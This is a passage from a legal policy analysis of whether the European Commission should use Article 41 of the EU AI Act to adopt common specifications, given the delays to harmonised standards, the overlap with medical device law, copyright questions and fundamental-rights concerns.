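Each specification would give a presumption of conformity only with its own law. A manufacturer that departed from both would have to justify its alternative to the device specification by safety and performance, and its alternative to the AI specification by how well it meets the AI Act's requirements. It would do both in a single assessment, because the AI Act requires such products to follow the assessment procedure in device law. The Commission would have to keep the two specifications consistent on subjects that both laws regulate, such as risk management. The legislature is trying to solve this problem with standards first. The Digital Omnibus requires the Commission to request standards, or similar documents, that help companies comply with both laws together.

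In 2026 the legislature considered ending the direct application of most of the AI Act to these products. According to a Council of the EU agenda for talks on 6 May, Parliament had proposed moving all or some of the product laws from Section A to Section B, where only a few of the Act's articles apply. Only machinery law was moved. Until it has its own standards or specifications for AI, machines that meet an Article 41 specification will be presumed to satisfy its AI requirements. Medical devices don't need a similar provision, because Article 41 still applies to them. The Omnibus did not amend Article 41.

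It did add Article 2(13), which could reduce the overlap for devices. Where a law in Section A gives equivalent or better protection, the Commission may limit the matching requirements of the AI Act, as long as overall protection does not fall. It must specify which products and requirements this covers, in delegated acts, by 2 August 2027. It might decide, for example, that device makers who follow the MDR's rules on risk management need not also follow the AI Act's. An Article 41 specification on risk management would then have little or no effect on them, and the Commission would have to use Article 9 of the MDR to add technical detail. Since that article has much looser conditions, limiting the AI Act could give the Commission more freedom to write rules for medical AI.

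The change is less likely to extend to bias or transparency. The preamble to the Omnibus lists both among the "specific risks inherent to AI systems" and describes the AI Act as complementing the product laws on these points without duplicating them. The Commission probably could not get round this by writing a device specification on bias and then calling device law equivalent. Article 2(13) refers to requirements in the product law, and a common specification is only a means of complying with those requirements.

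## Why has the Commission not used Article 41, and should it?

The Commission has not used Article 41 because it would rather wait for the standards. It has responded to their delay by planning guidance for companies and proposing a later start for the rules. In 2025 officials also said they lacked the time and resources to write common specifications. The later start has weakened that argument, but it has also made Article 41 harder to use, since the missing standards may now arrive before companies need them. If the standards are late again or turn out to be poor, the Commission will have to decide in 2027 whether to use Article 41.

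### From a missed deadline to a later start

CEN and CENELEC set up a joint committee on AI, JTC 21, in June 2021. The Commission sent them a standardisation request in May 2023, before the AI Act had passed. In 2025 it replaced that request to match the final law, noting that CEN and CENELEC had accepted the original. The standards were due by August 2025.

In April 2025 CEN and CENELEC said they would not finish the AI standards until 2026. Kroet's *EU Commission ready to step in if AI standards delayed* quotes a Commission spokesperson, Thomas Regnier, as responding that the Commission "might consider temporary alternative solutions" to guide companies. Regnier added that the standards were voluntary and that companies could develop high-risk systems without them. That is correct, but companies that do so have no presumption of conformity.

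By October the Commission was no longer considering common specifications as one of these solutions. Officials told EU lawmakers that they had too little time and too few resources, as reported by Bertuzzi (2025), in *EU Commission not considering mandatory requirements despite AI standards delays*. Less than ten months remained before many of the high-risk rules were due to apply. (Bertuzzi calls common specifications "mandatory", which is a little too strong, given the option of an equivalent solution.)

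In November 2025 the Commission proposed postponing the rules. In January 2026 the news site Euractiv reported on internal documents about a further fallback, non-binding guidelines for use until the standards arrive. CADE's *Commission prepares fallback guidelines amid delays to technical standards*, a summary of that report, adds that several standards were then not expected until April 2027. Some governments wanted to freeze parts of the Act until the standards existed, and the Commission hoped that guidelines would reduce the pressure for more delay.

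The Commission explained its position most fully on 12 February 2026, in a reply to the European Ombudsman, who investigates complaints about EU institutions. It wrote that it was "not planning to develop common specifications" at this stage, but could issue guidance to fill gaps left by the delay. It would reconsider if CEN and CENELEC delivered standards that did not satisfy the Act. The Commission therefore intends to issue guidance if standards are late and to consider common specifications only if they are inadequate, although Article 41 covers both situations.

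In July 2026 the European Parliament and Council of the EU adopted the Digital Omnibus on AI, which postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for systems in sensitive areas such as recruitment, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Recital 40 lists the "delayed availability of standards, common specifications, and alternative guidance" as one reason for the postponement. "Delayed" is an odd word here, because the Commission had said it was not planning to write common specifications. According to the recital, the Commission should also have support for companies in place "in due time", but the recital does not specify which kind.

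### Are the conditions of Article 41 met?

The Commission can use Article 41 only if a request for a standard has failed and no reference to a standard has been published or is expected. These conditions may be met for some requirements but not for others.

The Commission can no longer use Article 41 for quality management, at least on the points that a new harmonised standard covers. On 19 October 2026 it announced that it had published the reference to that standard, EN 18286:2026, which is the first under the AI Act, according to Ingenieros.es' *La Unión Europea publica la primera norma armonizada* (2026).

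For requirements that still have no published standard, the request has failed under Article 41 because CEN and CENELEC missed the deadline. A later deadline agreed with the Commission would complicate this. The last condition, that the Commission does not expect to publish a reference "within a reasonable period", is harder to assess. If the standards arrive by April 2027 and the Commission takes a few months to assess them, it could publish the references before December 2027. A court would probably call that reasonable, especially since, under the Act's preamble, the Commission should take technical complexity into account. The condition is therefore probably not met in December 2026, but it almost certainly will be if the standards slip into 2028.

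By postponing the rules, the legislature gave CEN and CENELEC more time and took away the Commission's best argument for replacing them. Under the original timetable, a standard published in autumn 2027 would have left providers of recruitment software without a presumption of conformity for more than a year after the rules began to apply. The Commission could easily have argued that this was too long to wait. Under the new timetable, the same standard would arrive just in time.

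The Commission can issue guidelines at any time, without a failed request or a vote by member states, but they give companies less protection. Suppose the guidelines recommend a test for bias in recruitment software, and a provider's system passes it. A national authority can still decide that the test was inadequate, and the provider then has to show that its system meets the Act's requirements. If the same test were in a common specification, the authority would have to start by presuming that the system complied.

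### Does the Commission have the time and the expertise?

The Swedish National Board of Trade, standards bodies and industry groups have objected to common specifications, citing unclear drafting procedures, the Commission's limited expertise, the risk of departing from international standards, and copyright.

The complaint about procedure is justified. When CEN and CENELEC write a standard, they hold a public enquiry and then a formal vote of their members. Article 41 does not say who should write the first draft of a specification or how the Commission should handle public comments. The Commission could fix much of this itself by publishing a procedure in advance. It put its draft specifications for high-risk diagnostic tests out for public comment, and could do the same for AI.

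The Commission's own account gives mixed evidence about its expertise. It chose to assess the AI standards with its own staff instead of outside consultants. In February 2025, about a dozen officials from the department that includes its AI Office and from the Joint Research Centre, its in-house science service, reviewed every draft standard. They found problems with the level of detail in the technical requirements, the relationships between the standards, and the scope of each one. The Commission says the review confirmed that it has the expertise to review standards. Seven of its officials are also registered as observers in JTC 21.

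But reviewing a standard is easier than writing one. An official can see that a draft gives no method for measuring accuracy and still be unable to devise one that works for both recruitment software and credit scoring. In defending industry's role in JTC 21, the Commission concedes that the work needs "highly technical profiles and industry expertise".

The Commission may also struggle to recruit that expertise. Corporate Europe Observatory, the campaign group whose complaint led to the Ombudsman's inquiry, wanted JTC 21 to follow rules like those for the Commission's expert groups. The Commission refused, partly because members of these groups must declare that they have no conflict of interest, which would exclude companies that provide AI systems. If the Commission is right, an expert group set up to draft common specifications would have to exclude these companies too. The Commission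 could still hear from industry through the advisory forum and public consultation, but companies would be commenting on a text instead of writing it.

The argument about time was strong in October 2025 but is weaker now. The postponement gave the Commission another sixteen months for systems such as recruitment software and another year for AI in regulated products. The Commission would struggle to claim in late 2027 that the deadline was a surprise. The argument about resources still holds, at least against writing specifications for every requirement, but it is much weaker against writing one or two short ones.

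### Would specifications depart from international standards?

Companies that sell AI systems worldwide want to follow one set of rules, and international standards offer the best chance of that. CEN and CENELEC can adopt or adapt them. If the Commission writes its own common specifications, companies might have to meet one set of rules in Europe and another elsewhere.

So far, though, the largest known difference from international standards comes from the AI Act itself and would exist whoever wrote the rules. ISO/IEC 42001, published in 2023, is the main international standard for managing AI within an organisation. The Commission concluded that it could not cover the Act's requirement for a quality management system, finding "foundational differences" in how the two texts treat risk and in what their management systems are for. CEN and CENELEC have since produced EN 18286 for this purpose.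 European companies may therefore need a separate standard even when the usual bodies write it.

The objection is stronger for technical methods, such as tests of whether a system resists tampering. European and international experts may want the same thing from these methods, so a separate Commission method would add costs for little benefit. The Commission could limit those costs by building on international methods where they exist, as it did when it aligned its rules for Annex XVI products with ISO 14971.

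### Copyright after Public.Resource.Org

The quickest way to write a specification on, say, risk management would be to repair the unfinished JTC 21 draft. But under CEN and CENELEC rules, experts who contribute to a standard assign the rights to exploit their contributions to the two organisations, for the benefit of the national standards bodies, which sell the finished standards. The Commission would need permission to copy the text, and the standards bodies would have little reason to give it, since anyone can read a common specification for free in the Official Journal.

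The standards bodies had already lost some control over access to their standards. In *Public.Resource.Org* (March 2024), the Court of Justice ruled that the public interest in free access to the law justified disclosing the harmonised standards requested in that case. The European Commission accepts that it must disclose standards that form part of EU law. In its view, a standard becomes part of EU law only once the Commission has published its reference. It also argues that it must still protect drafts and minutes, because disclosing them would harm the commercial interests of CEN and CENELEC.

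The judgment therefore weakens the copyright objection for standards with published references, whose text the Commission must already disclose on request. The objection still holds for drafts, which the Commission would most want to use under Article 41. The Commission could avoid the problem by describing the same methods in its own words, since copyright protects a text but not the technical ideas in it. This would add to the time specifications already take, but copyright is hardly a reason never to write them.

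### Who should settle questions of fundamental rights?

The main argument for using Article 41 is that some choices in an AI standard are political. Michael Veale and Frederik Zuiderveen Borgesius made an early version of this argument in *Demystifying the Draft EU Artificial Intelligence Act* (2021), saying that much of the Act's real rule-making would take place in private standards bodies with little experience of fundamental rights. Suppose recruitment software wrongly rejects 8% of qualified men and 11% of qualified women. An engineer can measure the gap, but deciding whether the law should tolerate it is a judgement about equality. If a standard set the acceptable gap at three percentage points, a private committee would in effect have made that decision for the whole EU.

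In its defence, the Commission says that before it publishes the reference to a standard, it assesses whether the standard offers the level of protection the Act requires. Member states and the European Parliament can object afterwards. But the Commission also says it has no power to interfere with the technical content of a standard that follows the proper procedure and matches the law. A figure such as three percentage points looks like technical content, and the Act sets no figure, so a reviewer who compares the standard with the Act may find nothing to reject.

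Common specifications would leave the decision to officials and governments, who answer to voters at least indirectly. Their decision would not necessarily be better, because Commission officials are not judges or experts on discrimination either, and governments that want to use AI in policing or welfare may prefer looser limits. But unlike the members of a standards committee, a government that votes for a poor rule has to defend it in public.

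The second complaint is that outsiders can hardly follow the committee's work. CEN and CENELEC share working documents only with the bodies taking part. Under their code of conduct, participants who use information from the discussions are not to reveal other participants' identities or affiliations. Even the Commission can see only which national standards body appointed each expert. The Commission cites a March 2025 survey in which civil society, public authorities, academics and "independents" made up more than half of the experts in JTC 21. Corporate Europe Observatory says that a few large companies dominate the work. Both could be true, because a count of experts does not measure influence and some independents may be consultants with industry clients, but outsiders cannot check this without a list of affiliations.

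Civil society does have a place in the process. The European Trade Union Confederation leads the committee's work on inclusiveness, and the consumer group ANEC has experts in every working group. Small Business Standards, which represents smaller firms, chairs the group that writes the standards on risk management and quality management. The EU helps pay for these organisations' standards work in all fields, with grants averaging €1.37 million a year to ANEC and €366,000 a year to the Confederation.

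The European Ombudsman, Teresa Anjinho, opened the inquiry in September 2025. In April 2026 she wrote to the Commission that the 2024 judgment had left open whether the public interest could also require access to minutes and lists of participants (European Ombudsman, *Meeting concerning how the European Commission ensures transparency, inclusiveness and accountability*).

The European Ombudsman's decision of 25 November 2026, *How the European Commission ensures transparency and accountability* (2026), reports no maladministration. Anjinho found that the Commission had taken concrete steps to keep the standards bodies accountable and had carried out a "meaningful substantive review" of the standards before approving them. But Anjinho also encouraged the Commission to press the standards bodies for more transparency and suggested how to do so. The European Ombudsman's announcement two days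 later, *Commission asked to enhance transparency around development of EU standards for AI* (2026), put that request in its headline.

The decision gives critics of the standards process some support, but it barely strengthens the case for using Article 41. If secrecy is the problem, CEN and CENELEC could publish their minutes and their experts' affiliations without rewriting the standards. The critics' stronger argument is about who has the authority to decide, which publishing minutes would not address. That argument also counts against guidelines, because the Commission could use them to take a position on fundamental rights without a vote by member states.

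### Two proposals to change the wider system

In May 2025 the Commission proposed amending about twenty other laws, on products such as lifts, radio equipment and protective clothing, so that it could adopt common specifications when suitable harmonised standards are missing. The proposals, a draft directive (COM(2025) 503) and a draft regulation (COM(2025) 504), are part of the Omnibus IV simplification package. They would not amend the AI Act or the MDR.

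The package could still affect AI indirectly. The laws on lifts and radio equipment, like those on medical devices, apply together with the AI Act. If the Commission used the new Article 2(13) to limit the AI Act's requirements for these products, the power in the product law would become more important than Article 41.

The second proposal, from autumn 2026, would replace Regulation (EU) No 1025/2012 with a new Regulation on European Standardisation. Adach (2026), in *Revision of Standardisation Regulation 1025/2012*, welcomed it on behalf of OpenForum Europe, a think tank that promotes open technology. The new regulation would affect Article 41 even if its wording stayed the same, because Article 41 relies on the 2012 regulation for both the request to the standards bodies and the committee that the Commission must inform. For example, if requests came with shorter deadlines, the standards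 bodies would miss them more often, and the Commission could meet the first condition of Article 41 sooner.

### What could the Commission do before December 2027?

The Commission's plan to wait for the standards and then reconsider is legally sensible, but it could leave the Commission short of time if a standard proves inadequate. Suppose CEN and CENELEC deliver a standard on training data in April 2027, and the Commission decides in July that it is too weak on discrimination. The Commission would then have only five months to write a specification, consult the advisory forum, win the vote of member states and give companies time to adapt. That is very little time, given how late it was with the specifications for Annex XVI products.

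The Commission cannot start the formal process early, because before preparing a draft act it has to inform the committee of member states that it considers the conditions of Article 41 to be met. But it can do the groundwork now. The Joint Research Centre could collect and compare methods for testing bias, and the AI Office could publish the procedure it would follow and ask the advisory forum which requirements matter most.

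Preparing common specifications has drawbacks. The experts in JTC 21 may put in less effort if they expect the Commission to overrule them, and the work will be wasted if the standards turn out well. A specification could also be short-lived, since a later standard would displace it, and companies might then have to adapt twice. These are good reasons to prepare them for only one or two requirements. Bias in training data is the best candidate, because the fundamental rights questions are hardest there and private bodies have the weakest claim to answer them. For cybersecurity or record-keeping, a late standard from CEN and CENELEC would probably be better than a hurried specification from the Commission.
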